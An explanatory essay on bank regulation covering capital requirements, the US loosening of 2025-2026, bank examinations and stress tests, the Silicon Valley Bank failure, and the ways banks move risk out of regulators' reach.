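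In practice the two effects don't cancel completely. Companies can usually deduct interest, but not dividends, from their taxable income, and lenders charge banks too little when they expect a rescue. A bank that replaces debt with capital loses some of both advantages. But these are costs to the bank, not to the country, because taxpayers gain what the bank loses. The FSB also distinguishes between private and social costs.

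The evidence at least partly supports Admati and Hellwig. The Basel Committee found that banks' costs of both debt and capital fell as they met the new requirements, and fell more at banks that had started with less capital. But selling new shares in a weak bank can be very costly for its existing owners, and borrowers who lose loans in a recession are hurt before investors revise their expectations. Admati and Hellwig's reply therefore works best for requirements introduced slowly and in good times.

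### The American loosening of 2025 and 2026

US regulators have recently moved towards lower requirements. They have made two of the changes final, and in March 2026 they proposed three more.

| Rule | Banks affected | Main change | Status in May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enhanced leverage ratio | The eight largest | From 5% to 3% plus half of one version of the bank's surcharge | Final |
| Community bank leverage ratio | Banks with under $10 billion of assets that choose it | From 9% to 8% | Final, taking effect on 1 July 2026 |
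| Remaining parts of Basel III | Mainly the largest international banks | One method of calculating risk-weighted assets instead of two | Proposed |
| Standardized risk weights | Most other banks | Lower weights for some assets | Proposed |
| Surcharge | The eight largest | From 2.7% to 2.3% on average | Proposed |

Regulators have also proposed changes to the stress tests that would lower required capital. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Regulatory Changes to Bank Capital Requirements* (2026) adds up the regulators' estimates. If all the rules took effect unchanged, required Tier 1 capital would fall by 5.6 to 7.9 percent, depending on the type of bank, and by 6 percent at the largest banks. These are percentages of the requirement itself, so a large bank that had to hold $10 billion of Tier 1 capital would have to hold $9.4 billion.

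Some of the changes would raise requirements instead. The new version of the remaining Basel III rules would by itself raise them by 1.6 percent at the largest banks, compared with 9 percent under a 2023 proposal. Banks outside the top group with more than $100 billion of assets would have to count most unrealized gains and losses on certain securities in their capital. That would raise their requirements by 2.6 percent, but the other changes would more than offset the increase.

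The Federal Reserve's *Regulatory Developments* (2026) says regulators want requirements that match risk more closely, a simpler calculation for the largest banks and a better measure of systemic risk in the surcharge. They also think the present rules discourage banks from offering mortgages. Supporters of a lower leverage ratio argue, as Bank C illustrated, that when the ratio is a large bank's tightest limit, government bonds need as much capital as risky loans, so the bank has less reason to own or trade the bonds. The Congressional Research Service adds that lower requirements would reduce banks' funding costs and could lead them to lend more.

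Some of these are good reasons to change how requirements are calculated, but they don't show that the total capital required should fall. A regulator could lower the leverage ratio and raise the risk-weighted requirement to compensate.

Barr opposes the cut. He calculates that the final and proposed rules together would remove $60 billion of capital from the eight largest banks, which own about 60 percent of the industry's assets. He argues that American requirements were already near the low end of the range that researchers consider best, and that in most studies slightly too much capital reduces growth a little, while slightly too little makes crises much more likely. He also rejects the idea that banks need lighter rules to compete with other lenders, and would prefer stricter rules for those lenders' unsafe practices.

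By a rough calculation, a very small increase in the risk of a crisis would outweigh the banks' saving from the loosening. If the banks replaced all $60 billion of capital with debt and saved 8 percentage points a year on it, as in the bankers' version of the earlier example, they would save $4.8 billion a year. Barr's figures imply a US economy of about $32 trillion, so a crisis that cost 20 percent of GDP would cost $6.4 trillion. Raising the yearly chance of such a crisis by 0.075 percentage points, or about one extra crisis in 1,300 years, would wipe out the saving. If a crisis cost 60 percent of GDP, one extra crisis in 4,000 years would be enough. Cheaper credit might be worth more to the economy than the banks' own saving, which would raise these thresholds. But no study of banking crises is precise enough to detect a change that small, so neither Barr nor his opponents can settle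 the matter with data.

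## Do examiners and stress tests change what banks do?

Examiners make banks safer, and the evidence for this is better than most evidence on capital requirements because researchers have had good natural experiments. It is less clear that examiners act in time on the problems they find, and they failed to do so at Silicon Valley Bank in 2023.

### Inside an examination

American examiners may look at all of a bank's records and question its officers under oath. A team usually visits a small bank every 12 to 18 months to read a sample of loan files, check whether the borrowers are paying and what their collateral is worth, and interview the managers. If the examiners think a borrower won't repay, they can make the bank record the loss at once, which reduces its capital. Examiners monitor the largest banks continuously and examine them several times a year.

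The team then grades the bank under a system called CAMELS, which stands for capital adequacy, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity (whether the bank can find cash when it needs it) and sensitivity to market risk, such as a rise in interest rates. Examiners grade each component, and the bank as a whole, from 1 (the best) to 5. They give special consideration to management when they set the overall grade, so it is not an average of the component grades. According to Mondaq's *FFIEC Proposes Comprehensive Revisions To The CAMELS Rating System* (2026), US regulators adopted the system in 1979 and last changed it in 1996. The grades are secret, but a bad one can raise a bank's deposit insurance premium and block its mergers.

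Examiners who find a problem usually begin with a private demand called a "matter requiring attention" (MRA). For more serious deficiencies they can issue a "matter requiring immediate attention", according to the Federal Reserve's *Supervision and Regulation Report* (2026). They send either one in writing to the bank's managers and directors. The bank normally draws up a plan and a timetable, and supervisors track its progress. If the bank is slow to act, they can negotiate a memorandum of understanding, which is still an informal step. The next step is a formal enforcement action, which the Fed publishes. It can be a written agreement, a cease-and-desist order or a fine. Supervisors can also stop a bank from growing or paying dividends.

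Much of bank supervision is secret, so outsiders rarely see what examiners achieve. Reverse causation is also a problem because examiners spend the most time on the riskiest banks. Three studies get around reverse causation in different ways.

### When the supervisors quit

In 1983 the federal board that regulated savings and loan associations, or thrifts, moved a regional office from Little Rock, Arkansas, to Dallas. Thrifts took insured deposits and mostly made home loans. Of the 48 people in the office's supervision division, 37 quit rather than move. Most of the other eleven were clerks or junior assistants. Only two worked in the field, and they divided almost 500 thrifts in five states between them. Later in the decade, three thrifts per supervisor was considered a normal maximum. A separate staff examined the thrifts, and the number of examinations also fell sharply and did not return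 to its earlier level until 1986.

Kandrac and Schlusche (2018), in *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking*, treat the move as a natural experiment because it was unrelated to the condition of the thrifts. Texas had been trying to get the office since the 1950s, and the official reason for the move was that Dallas was easier to reach. They compare federally chartered thrifts in the district with thrifts elsewhere that followed the same rules, so the difference comes from supervision alone.

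The thrifts that lost their supervisors raised the share of their assets in risky real estate by about 7 percentage points. They also grew much faster and used accounting tricks to make their capital look larger. For a thrift with $3 of capital per $100 of assets, a 43 percent loss on the extra $7 of real estate would have wiped out its capital.

The severe property crash that later hit Texas does not seem to explain the failures that followed, because commercial banks in the same area, which had a different supervisor, showed no similar pattern. An earlier version of the study (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2017) also found that the additional risk-taking stopped once supervisors and examiners arrived from other parts of the country. The board sent in 250 of them for six weeks in 1986.

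The unsupervised thrifts were more likely to fail. Their failures also cost the deposit insurer more, partly because the thrifts owned more bad assets and partly because they stayed open longer after becoming insolvent (Kandrac and Schlusche 2021).

The experiment was very clean but extreme. Supervision almost disappeared for two years, just after Congress had allowed thrifts into riskier businesses, and many thrifts had so little capital that their owners had almost nothing to lose. The study is strong evidence against having no supervisors, but it can't show how much a bank's behavior would change if it had 16 examiners instead of 20.

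### The largest bank in a small district

*The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2016) addresses that question more directly. The Fed divides the country into twelve districts, and each district's staff concentrate on its largest banks. A bank that ranks fourth by size in one district might rank twelfth in another. Banks in their district's top five received 15 to 50 percent more supervisory hours than similarly sized banks outside it, according to the New York Fed's research blog, Liberty Street Economics (2016).

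Hirtle and colleagues matched top-ranked banks with lower-ranked banks in other districts that were similar in size, complexity and type of lending. The share of loans in serious arrears was roughly 15 to 25 percent lower at the top-ranked banks. Their profits and share returns were also steadier, especially in downturns. They estimate that 20 percent more supervisory hours is associated with 9 to 10 percent lower earnings volatility. A reduction of that size moves a bank as far from failure as 1.5 to 2 percentage points of extra capital would, more than the lowest surcharge on the most systemically important banks.

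Closer attention did not seem to hurt the banks, which grew about as fast as their matches and were about as profitable. That is surprising if supervision mainly produces paperwork. One possible explanation is that examiners strengthen a bank's own risk managers in arguments with colleagues who want to make more loans. But the data on hours can't show which of the examiners' activities made the difference.

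The design is weaker than the Dallas one, since nobody moved banks between districts. A bank that dominates its region may be safer simply because it has loyal customers and little competition. Hirtle and colleagues tried to allow for this and got similar results, but they acknowledge they can't rule it out. If a district has a fixed number of examiners, extra hours at its top banks may also mean fewer hours at smaller ones, so some of the gap could come from smaller banks becoming riskier.

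### Two examiners, one bank

The third study, *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014) by Sumit Agarwal, David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi, compares the grades that state and federal examiners gave the same banks. Many American banks have a state charter, and state and federal examiners take turns examining them on a fixed schedule. Since a bank can't choose which examiner comes next, any regular difference between the grades must come from the examiners.

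Federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners did, and state examiners partly reversed those downgrades when they next examined the banks. Under federal examiners, banks reported more bad loans, lower profits and higher capital ratios. "Inconsistent Regulators" attributes the difference between examiners partly to state officials' greater concern for the local economy and partly to differences in resources.

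States with more lenient examiners also had more bank failures. This is weaker evidence than the gap in grades, because states differ in many ways and the rotation doesn't remove those differences. The gap in grades is still a problem for treating a CAMELS grade as a measurement, since the same bank could get a 2 or a 3 depending on which regulator's turn it was to examine it.

### How a stress test works

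A stress test estimates a bank's losses and remaining capital in a hypothetical severe recession. The Fed runs one every year for the largest banks, 32 of them in 2026. Suppose one of these banks, Bank D, has risk-weighted assets of 100 and common equity of 12.

1. The Fed writes a scenario. In the 2026 version, which the Federal Reserve (2026) published in February, unemployment rises to 10 percent, house prices fall by about 30 percent and commercial property prices fall by 39 percent.
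2. The Fed's models estimate the losses on each kind of loan. If 10 percent of mortgage borrowers default and the bank recovers 70 percent of what they owe, it loses 3 percent of its mortgages. Suppose all of Bank D's losses, including those on trading, come to 8.
3. Other models estimate what the bank would earn before these losses. For Bank D this is 5, so its capital falls from 12 to 9.
4. The fall of 3, plus a year's planned dividends of 0.5, gives a "stress capital buffer" of 3.5 percent. For the tested banks this replaces the fixed 2.5 percent buffer of Basel III, and it can't be lower than 2.5.
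5. Bank D must therefore have common equity of 4.5 + 3.5 = 8 percent of its risk-weighted assets. The largest banks add their surcharge. A bank that falls below its total faces automatic limits on dividends and bonuses.

The test thus bases a bank's capital requirement on its projected losses in a hypothetical crisis. If Bank D makes riskier loans, the models should project larger losses and its requirement should rise. Whether it rises enough depends on how good the models are and on whether the next crisis resembles the hypothetical one.

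### The tests since 2009

The first big American stress test took place during the crisis in early 2009, when investors didn't know which large banks were insolvent. Officials examined the 19 largest using a common scenario and published the results for each bank in May. Under that scenario, losses could reach about $600 billion over two years, and ten banks needed a total of $75 billion more capital. The Treasury promised to supply whatever they couldn't raise from investors, but nearly all of them managed without its money.

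It is hard to tell how much the test helped end the panic, because share prices had started to recover in March and the government was supporting banks in several other ways. Donald Morgan, Stavros Peristiani and Vanessa Savino studied how share prices reacted to the results. They found that investors had largely worked out which banks were short of capital, but learned something from the size of the gaps. The Treasury's promise probably mattered as much as the test's calculations, because it let officials publish bad news without starting a run. European officials had no comparable promise behind their early tests. The Belgian-French bank Dexia passed one in July 2011 and needed a rescue that October.

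Later tests changed what banks did in ordinary times. Viral Acharya, Allen Berger and Raluca Roman found that tested banks reduced their lending, particularly to riskier borrowers. Kristle Cortés, Yuliya Demyanyk and colleagues found much the same in loans to small businesses. The banks most affected by the tests moved their lending away from risky areas and raised interest rates in places where they had branches. But total lending to small businesses did not fall, because smaller banks that don't take the test lent in their place.

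That helps the small businesses, but it means some of the risk only moved from large banks to small ones. This may still be an improvement, since the failure of a small bank does less damage.

### Should banks know the models?

For years the Fed published its scenarios and described its models in general terms, but kept the details secret, mainly to stop banks from gaming the test. Suppose the models project a loss of 5 percent on hotel loans and 8 percent on shop loans, when the true figure for both is 8. A bank that knows this can move its lending from shops to hotels and reduce its required capital without reducing its risk. If all 32 banks do this, they will all hold hotel loans when hotels get into trouble. Banks might also copy the Fed's models instead of developing their own, and then they would all make the same mistakes.

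An older stress test shows a risk of publishing the model. From 2002, the regulator of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac set a capital requirement using a stress test that it had published in full. Scott Frame, Kristopher Gerardi and Paul Willen found that the regulator never updated the model while the rule was in force, and that the model assumed too mild a fall in house prices. Both companies were passing the test not long before the government took them over in 2008. A model written into a public rule is slow to change, though a regulator can publish a model and still keep it flexible.

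The case for openness is also strong. The test sets a legal requirement worth billions of dollars, and banks had no way to check the formula. Outsiders might also catch errors in the models. *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*, a theoretical paper by Yaron Leitner and Basil Williams, shows that secrecy can discourage useful lending. A bank that doesn't know how the regulator will treat a sound loan may refuse to make it for fear of failing the test. The paper concludes that some disclosure can be best even if it leads to some gaming, depending on how much banks like risk and how harmful a shortage of capital would be.

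In December 2024, banking trade groups sued the Fed in Ohio, seeking more openness and a say in how it makes the rules. The Fed had already said that month that it would revise the tests, and it made the changes final on 30 September 2026 (Federal Reserve, 2026). It will invite public comment every year on its scenarios and on any important change to its models. From 2028, it will also calculate each bank's buffer from the average of its last two results. The Fed expects this to roughly halve the yearly swings in requirements and leave their overall level about the same, according to the Chinese-language *Fed Passes Stress Test Reform by Six Votes to One* (Bao, 2026).

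Averaging smooths out real changes in risk as well as errors in the models. If Bank D makes many more risky loans and its result goes from 3.5 to 5.5, its buffer will rise to only 4.5 in the first year. For that year, the bank holds less capital than the test implies it needs.

Barr cast the only vote against. In a statement reported by TNOnline (2026), a Brazilian news site, he warned that the Fed would be relying on a test that lacked credibility and was no longer a sound way to judge the largest banks' capital. Christopher Appel, a former Fed official at the campaign group Better Markets, wants to stop using the test to set capital requirements. According to Bao, he would keep it as a flexible tool for finding weaknesses and challenging banks' assumptions. This would avoid much of the conflict over secrecy, because banks would have less reason to game the test or sue over it if it set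 no legal requirement. But it would also remove the automatic link between a bad result and a higher capital requirement, which is the test's main strength.

The trade groups dropped their lawsuit on 3 December 2026, after the industry had got most of what it asked for (Hill 2026, Law360). The groups said the Fed now disclosed the equations, variables and coefficients in its models before the test, according to a Chinese report, *Fed Stress Tests Become More Transparent* (CFi.CN 2026).

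All 32 banks passed the Fed's stress test in 2026. Their total capital fell by less than in any test since 2020 (Campbell, 2026, *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake*). The result had no effect on their capital requirements, because the Fed had frozen the buffers until 2027. The smaller fall could mean that the banks were safer or that the test was easier, and we can't tell which from the headline result.

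### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) took deposits from technology start-ups and their investors. Its assets tripled from $71 billion at the end of 2019 to $211 billion at the end of 2021, and it put much of the money into long-term bonds. Those bonds were safe from default, but their market value fell when interest rates rose in 2022. By year-end, the unrealized losses on the bonds it planned to hold to maturity were almost as large as its capital. About 94 percent of its deposits were above the insurance limit, so depositors had a strong reason to withdraw their money. On 9 March 2023 they withdrew $42 billion, about a quarter of its deposits, and they were trying to withdraw another $100 billion the next morning when the authorities closed the bank.

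The Fed published a review of its own conduct that April, under Barr's direction. It included an unusual amount of confidential material, so the sequence of events is well known.

| Date | What the Fed's supervisors did |
|---|---|
| November 2021 | Made six demands about how SVB managed its cash, two of them urgent |
| May 2022 | Made three urgent demands about the board's oversight, risk management and internal audit |
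| August 2022 | Rated the bank's governance deficient and started work on a memorandum of understanding |
| November 2022 | Criticized the way SVB modelled its interest-rate risk |
| March 2023 | Had 31 demands still open, about three times the average for similar banks, and had not finished the memorandum |

Supervisors saw many of SVB's problems. The bank had been breaking its own limits on interest-rate risk on and off since 2017, but they made no formal demand about this until rates had already risen steeply. In April 2022 the bank dealt with one breach by changing the assumptions in its model rather than its bond holdings. The supervisors then spent more than six months on a memorandum that would have been only an informal measure.

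The review blamed SVB's managers first, the supervisors second, and also a change in policy. In 2018 Congress raised the asset threshold at which banks automatically face stricter rules from $50 billion to $250 billion, but let the Fed apply them to banks above $100 billion. The Fed used that power sparingly in 2019. SVB was not subject to the full version of Basel III's 30-day cash rule, and it would not have taken its first stress test until 2024. The review estimated that under the earlier rules, SVB would have fallen 9 percent short of the cash requirement in December 2022 and 17 percent short in February 2023. Staff also told the reviewers that they had felt pressure in those years to reduce the burden on banks and to collect more evidence before acting.

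Randal Quarles, who led the Fed's supervision from 2017 to 2021, rejected this reading. Michelle Bowman, then a Fed governor and now its vice chair for supervision, objected that one board member had run the review in a few weeks, and called for an independent one. The critics have a good point about the rules. The Fed's 2022 stress scenario assumed that interest rates would fall, which would have raised the value of SVB's bonds, so the bank might well have passed. A rule designed for 30 days of withdrawals would not have stopped a two-day run either. Supervisors already had the legal power to act on everything they had found.

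The argument about tone is harder to dismiss, though the evidence for it comes largely from interviews. Officials who wait for more proof will act later, and at SVB the delay mattered more than any gap in what they knew. SVB's failure was also systemic, and the government guaranteed all deposits there and at Signature Bank, which failed two days later, to stop the panic from spreading. Five years earlier, Congress had decided that banks of this size didn't automatically need the stricter rules.

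### The narrowing of 2025 and 2026

People on both sides of that dispute agree that SVB's supervisors should have concentrated on interest rates and cash. Bowman and the heads of the other agencies conclude that examiners spend too much time on procedures and paperwork. Since October 2025 the Fed has told examiners to focus on significant threats to a bank's safety. In February 2026 it began reviewing every open MRA of this kind, and it is closing those that don't meet the new standard or turning them into "observations". It has also cut back "horizontal reviews", in which examiners look at the same issue at many banks. The Fed says this will avoid duplicate work and leave more time for serious risks, but comparing banks is also how supervisors notice that they are all making the same mistake.

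The Fed is also reducing its staff. In October 2025 newspapers reported on an internal memo in which Bowman planned to shrink the Board's supervision division by about 30 percent, to around 350 people, by the end of 2026. The plan covered only the Board in Washington, while most of the Fed's examiners work for its twelve regional banks. Barr said in June 2026 that staffing at the Board was already sharply lower, but he gave no figure.

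In late August 2026, the FDIC and the OCC went further and put the new approach into a binding rule, which took effect on 2 November. The rule defines an "unsafe or unsound practice", the legal ground for many enforcement actions. According to the National Law Review's *OCC and FDIC Finalize Standards for Unsafe or Unsound Practices and MRAs* (2026), a practice must now depart from generally accepted standards of prudence and must also have materially harmed the bank's finances, be likely to do so if it continues, or present a material risk of loss to the deposit insurance fund. The standard for an MRA is slightly lower and requires either a reasonable expectation of such harm or loss, or an actual violation of banking law. Examiners can still write down smaller weaknesses, but the bank doesn't have to fix them.

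Supporters of the rule want to stop examiners from overreaching and to make them treat similar banks alike. The difference between state and federal grades suggests that examiners do treat similar banks differently. American Action Forum's *Bank Supervision* (2026) adds that MRAs are expensive for banks to address even though they aren't formally binding. It also argues that the rule is unlikely to change much unless examiners' habits change too.

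On 4 December 2026 the FFIEC (2026), the council that coordinates the agencies' examinations, finished a revision of CAMELS along the same lines. Grades are to depend on factors that materially affect a bank's financial condition. The May draft would have ended the special consideration for management. It would also generally have let examiners grade management 3 or worse for weak risk management only if the weakness created a material financial risk. Travis Hill, the FDIC's chairman, said the aim was to move the emphasis away from a bank's process for managing risks. Jonathan Gould, who heads the OCC, thought the draft did not go far enough. ABA Banking Journal's *Regulators release proposed changes to CAMELS rating system* (2026) reports his complaint that the management grade has tended to repeat problems already counted under other headings.

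If so, the repeated part of the grade adds little. A low management grade is most useful at a bank whose finances still look healthy, because it can come before the losses. Barr similarly objects that risk management points to future trouble, while financial results describe the past. SVB was in this position in August 2022, when its supervisors rated its governance deficient but not its capital or liquidity. Under the Fed's separate rating system for large institutions, that one grade meant SVB no longer counted as "well managed". The Fed changed the system in January 2026, and a bank with the same grades would now keep the label.

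None of the three studies tested a change in what examiners look for, so the new focus is largely untested. The staff cuts are easier to judge, because in two of the studies banks took more risk when supervisors spent less time on them. Examiners might make up for some of the lost hours by ignoring trivial problems, provided they can tell which ones are trivial. That will not be easy with the new standard. *Undefined 'material financial risk' in CAMELS rule draws fire* (Campbell, 2026) reports that banks, credit unions and supervisors all complain that the draft did not define material financial risk. The council's revision is also only a recommendation, which each agency has to adopt for itself. The OCC expects to propose its own version soon, and *OCC Comptroller Gould Backs FFIEC Revisions to CAMELS Rating System* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that its examiners will use the old grades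 until then.

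## How do firms move risk out of a regulator's reach?

Regulatory arbitrage means restructuring or moving an activity so that it carries the same risk under lighter rules. It is often legal. A bank can describe a risk so that it counts for less, pass it to a firm that the rules don't cover, or book it in a country with weaker rules. Bank C's swap of business loans for government bonds wasn't arbitrage, because its required capital fell as a result of holding safer assets.

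### Banks that graded their own loans

Basel I, the first international capital standard (1988), sorted assets into a few groups with fixed risk weights. A loan to a shaky company required as much capital as a loan to a sound one but paid more interest, so banks had a reason to prefer the shaky company. From 2007, Basel II tried to fix this by letting banks use their own models to estimate each borrower's chance of defaulting within a year, with higher estimates leading to higher risk weights. Supervisors had to approve the models, but many banks had more than 100 of them, with thousands of parameters.

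*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) studies Germany, where 45 of the 1,603 banks in the data chose to use their own models. Supervisors approved the models one loan portfolio at a time, so for several years a bank's estimates determined its required capital for some loans but not yet for others.

Suppose a toolmaker borrows from two of these banks. Both estimate the chance that the toolmaker will default, but a low estimate reduces the capital requirement at only one of them. Behn and colleagues compared loans to the same company in the same year and found that estimates were 22 to 29 percent lower when they affected the capital requirement. For a typical borrower, that means reporting a chance of default of roughly 0.28 percent instead of 0.38 percent, which lowers the requirement by about 12.5 to 17.5 percent.

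The averages for 2008 to 2012 show how far the reports were from what the loans did.

| | Estimates determined capital | Estimates did not yet count |
|---|---|---|
| Average reported chance of default | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Actual default rate, lowest and highest year | 2.1% to 3.0% | 1.9% to 2.6% |
| Average risk weight | 49.0% | 61.6% |
| Average loss rate | 0.51% | 0.49% |
| Average interest rate | 8.8% | 7.9% |

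Where default estimates determined the capital requirement, actual defaults exceeded the estimates in every year. The banks also charged these borrowers more interest, which suggests they knew the loans were risky. If actual default rates had determined the requirement, the banks would have needed €34.7 billion more capital for these loans, an increase of 76 percent.

A recession in the middle of the period does not seem to explain the gap, because the same banks' estimates for their other loans were about right in 2008 and slightly too pessimistic afterwards. Supervisors approved the banks' best-developed models first, and these were better at predicting which borrowers would default but still underestimated the overall level of risk. The gap was larger at banks that were short of capital and under the version of the rules that gave banks more discretion.

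This doesn't require fraud, and Behn and colleagues don't allege it. Estimates for existing customers did not drop when their loans came under the new rules. But estimates for new loans made in the year after the reform fell short of actual defaults in 2009 by about 0.8 percentage points more than estimates for loans made the year before. Behn and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target. For example, a loan officer who hears that a customer is about to lose its biggest contract has less reason to put that into the model. AI developers that test their own models could face a similar temptation if the results determined how strictly a government treated them.

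American evidence points the same way. In a syndicated loan, several banks lend jointly to one company, so their estimates of the loan's risk should agree. Plosser and Santos, in *Banks' incentives and inconsistent risk models*, found that banks with less capital reported lower risk, especially for large, risky and opaque loans, so the capital requirement was weakest at the banks that most needed it. *Banks' incentives and the quality of internal risk models*, an earlier version of the study, put the difference in estimated default rates at up to 1 percentage point. That could raise the Tier 1 capital ratio on a typical loan portfolio by as much as a third, for instance from 9 to 12 percent, without adding any capital.

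Basel II also favoured the banks whose failure would do the most damage. Only the largest German banks could afford internal risk models, and their lending grew about 9 percent relative to that of banks that kept the fixed risk weights. Basel III still allows internal models but gives banks less choice in how they build them.

### Selling a loan and keeping the risk

Securitization, in which a bank packages loans and sells them to investors, is supposed to move the risk out of the bank. Before 2008, banks found a way to move the loans but keep the risk. A bank would set up a separate company, called a conduit, to buy assets that typically lasted three to five years. The conduit paid for them by selling short-term debt, mostly due within 30 days, to money market funds and other cautious investors. The bank guaranteed that these investors would be repaid.

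Regulators distinguished between two kinds of guarantee. A credit guarantee covered losses on the assets, so the bank needed as much capital as if it owned them. A liquidity guarantee was supposed to cover only a temporary shortage of cash, and it lapsed if the assets defaulted. But the contracts defined default so narrowly that the debt owed to investors almost always came due before the guarantee lapsed. *Securitization without risk transfer* (Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez, 2013) explains that liquidity guarantees therefore covered nearly all the losses too.

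American regulators required no capital for a liquidity guarantee until 2004, when a rule issued in July set the charge at a tenth of the full requirement. Under the 8 percent requirement then in force, a bank needed 8 of capital to hold 100 of loans with a risk weight of 100 percent, but only 0.8 to provide a liquidity guarantee for them under the new rule. If the loans lost 5, the loss would be less than the capital required for holding them but more than the capital required for the guarantee.

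| | Bank owns the loans | Conduit owns them, with the bank's liquidity guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Loans | 100 | 100 |
| Required capital in the US after July 2004 | 8 | 0.8 |
| Loss that falls on the bank | 5 | 5 |
| Required capital minus the loss | 3 | −4.2 |

The bank with the conduit has to cover the missing 4.2 with capital that was supporting its other assets. Most European countries required no capital for the liquidity guarantee. Under Basel II's standard method, which some European banks had adopted by 2007, the requirement was a fifth of the full amount, or 1.6. Many sponsors also gave a full credit guarantee on 5 to 10 percent of the assets, so they usually needed a little capital even where the liquidity guarantee required none.

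The American leverage ratio ignored risk weights, so it could have covered the assets held in conduits. Banks avoided it by selling outsiders a note that absorbed a conduit's expected losses, which let them take the conduit off their books. These notes were small because past defaults had been rare. An industry group estimated that they came to only about 0.1 percent of conduit assets.

Banks seem to have used conduits mainly to save capital. Acharya and colleagues estimate that a conduit earned its bank about 0.10% of assets a year. Holding capital equal to 8% of those assets would have cost the bank an extra 0.40% a year, while holding 0.8% cost only an extra 0.04%. Banks with less capital relative to their total assets made more use of liquidity guarantees. They did not make more use of credit guarantees, which gave investors nearly the same protection but saved no capital.

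The conduits' debt grew from $650 billion in January 2004 to $1.3 trillion in July 2007. On 9 August the French bank BNP Paribas stopped withdrawals from three funds that had invested in mortgage securities, and many investors then refused to renew their loans to conduits. By December the conduits' debt had fallen to $833 billion. Citigroup alone had sponsored conduits with $93 billion of debt, slightly more than its Tier 1 capital.

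The banks had avoided the capital requirement while keeping almost all of the risk. No investor with a credit or liquidity guarantee had suffered a default by the end of 2008. Losses on the assets aren't public, but if they were between 5 and 15 percent, the sponsors would have lost $68 billion to $204 billion and outside investors $1.7 billion to $5.2 billion.

### Lending that really left the banks

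Banks also sell loans outright, without a guarantee. *The Rise of Shadow Banking* (Irani, Iyer and colleagues, 2021) tracks who owned shares in large American corporate loans from 1993 to 2014. It compares banks that held shares in the same loan, so a change in the borrower's prospects can't explain why one bank sold its share and another kept it. Banks whose capital had weakened sold more, and the buyers were often investment funds and other lenders without insured deposits.

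A fairly large fall in the lending banks' capital (one standard deviation) was associated with a rise of 3.25 percentage points in the share of a loan that non-banks funded, from an average of about 23 percent. To check whether capital was the cause, the study used details of the American version of Basel III that banks hadn't expected. These left some banks short of capital for reasons unrelated to their corporate lending, and those banks also sold more loans.

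Home lending also shifted away from banks. Greg Buchak and colleagues found that non-banks' share of new American mortgages doubled between 2007 and 2015, and they attributed most of the growth to the regulation of traditional banks. Technology also contributed, because online lenders could process some applications more cheaply. So not all of the growth outside banks is regulatory arbitrage, and a borrower who gets a cheaper loan from a more efficient lender is better off.

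Since then, private credit, in which investment funds lend directly to companies, has become a large business, and banks lend to the funds. Barr puts American banks' credit commitments to other financial firms at more than $2.6 trillion in the second half of 2025. The Federal Reserve reported in June 2026 that loans to these firms were still growing and few were in arrears. It also said that several prominent defaults had raised concern about private credit. Some banks were reconsidering how they manage the collateral for such loans.

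For comparison, American banks had $2.23 trillion of tangible common equity, a strict measure of capital, at the end of 2025. The $2.6 trillion is the most that borrowers can draw, not what banks expect to lose. A 5 percent loss on that full amount would be $130 billion, or about 6 percent of the banks' capital. The funds' own investors would also take losses before the banks did. If a fund buys $100 of loans with $60 from its investors and $40 from a bank, the loans must lose more than $60 before the bank loses anything.

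The demand for cash may be a bigger worry than the losses. In a crisis, many funds could draw on their credit lines in the same week, while banks are trying to keep depositors calm. If the funds sell assets instead, they push down the prices of similar assets that banks own.

### Weaker rules abroad

Conduits also carried risk across borders. The German bank IKB sponsored a conduit with $16.7 billion of debt, whose assets were almost all repackaged American loans and bonds. Spain and Portugal required banks to hold full capital against guarantees to conduits, and their banks sponsored none. Two countries are a small sample, and their banks may have differed in other ways, but Acharya and colleagues found the same pattern among individual banks.

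Joel Houston, Chen Lin and Yue Ma found in *Regulatory Arbitrage and International Bank Flows* (2012) that banks had moved funds to countries with fewer regulations, especially developed countries that protected property and creditors well. Weak rules alone did not attract much money. The study of lending limits in 119 countries suggested that borrowers can go abroad too.

A government that cuts its capital requirement helps its banks compete, while foreigners bear part of the damage if those banks fail. In the bankers' version of the earlier example, a bank with $100 of funding saves 40 cents a year if $5 of it is capital instead of $10. A country that requires only $5 lets its banks undercut foreign rivals by up to that much, and the rivals will ask their own governments for the same treatment. Each government therefore has a reason to cut first, even though it might prefer that everyone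 require $10.

The Basel standards are meant to prevent this by setting a common minimum. But they bind banks only through national rules, because legislatures have not given the Basel Committee authority over their countries' banks. The Committee can't fine a government that adopts the standards late or in a weaker form. In 2007 American banks were still under Basel I while several European banks had moved to Basel II. Barr says the American proposal of March 2026 falls short of Basel III in several ways, and he fears that other countries will respond with cuts of their own.

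A common standard removes the advantage of moving a risk abroad, but it can also spread a mistake, such as a wrong risk weight, to every country that adopts it. Basel II introduced the internal models that German banks used to reduce their capital requirements. Banks in the euro area needed no risk-weighted capital for government bonds, so the rules gave them no reason to limit their holdings before the debt crisis that began in 2009.

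### Does arbitrage make regulation pointless?

The evidence suggests that regulation can do more than move risk somewhere else. German banks' models removed about 43 percent of the capital that actual defaults would have required, a serious loss that still left more than half in place. In the American loan market, a large fall in bank capital moved about 3 percent of a typical loan to non-banks. Banks that used conduits came much closer to escaping the rule completely, because two nearly identical guarantees had very different capital requirements. Regulators could have prevented this by requiring the same capital for both, as Spain and Portugal did.

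The effect of moving risk depends on how the new owner is funded. Irani and colleagues found that during the 2008 crisis, companies whose loans had more non-bank funding lost more credit and did not replace it with other loans of the same kind. Prices of those loans also fell further. The effects were strongest for loans owned by hedge funds or securities dealers, whose own funding could disappear quickly. Both well-capitalized banks and non-banks with more stable funding bought loans during the crisis, but not enough to offset the shock. Irani and colleagues draw no conclusion about whether non-bank lending is good for the economy overall.

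A loan is probably safer in a fund whose investors have committed their money for ten years than in a bank with little capital and depositors who can withdraw at any time. It is probably less safe in a fund that borrows heavily for a month at a time, and if the fund borrows from a bank, much of the risk may return to the banking system. Counting the loans that have left banks doesn't distinguish these cases, so regulators also need to know how much the loans' new owners have borrowed, when they must repay it and which banks have promised them cash.

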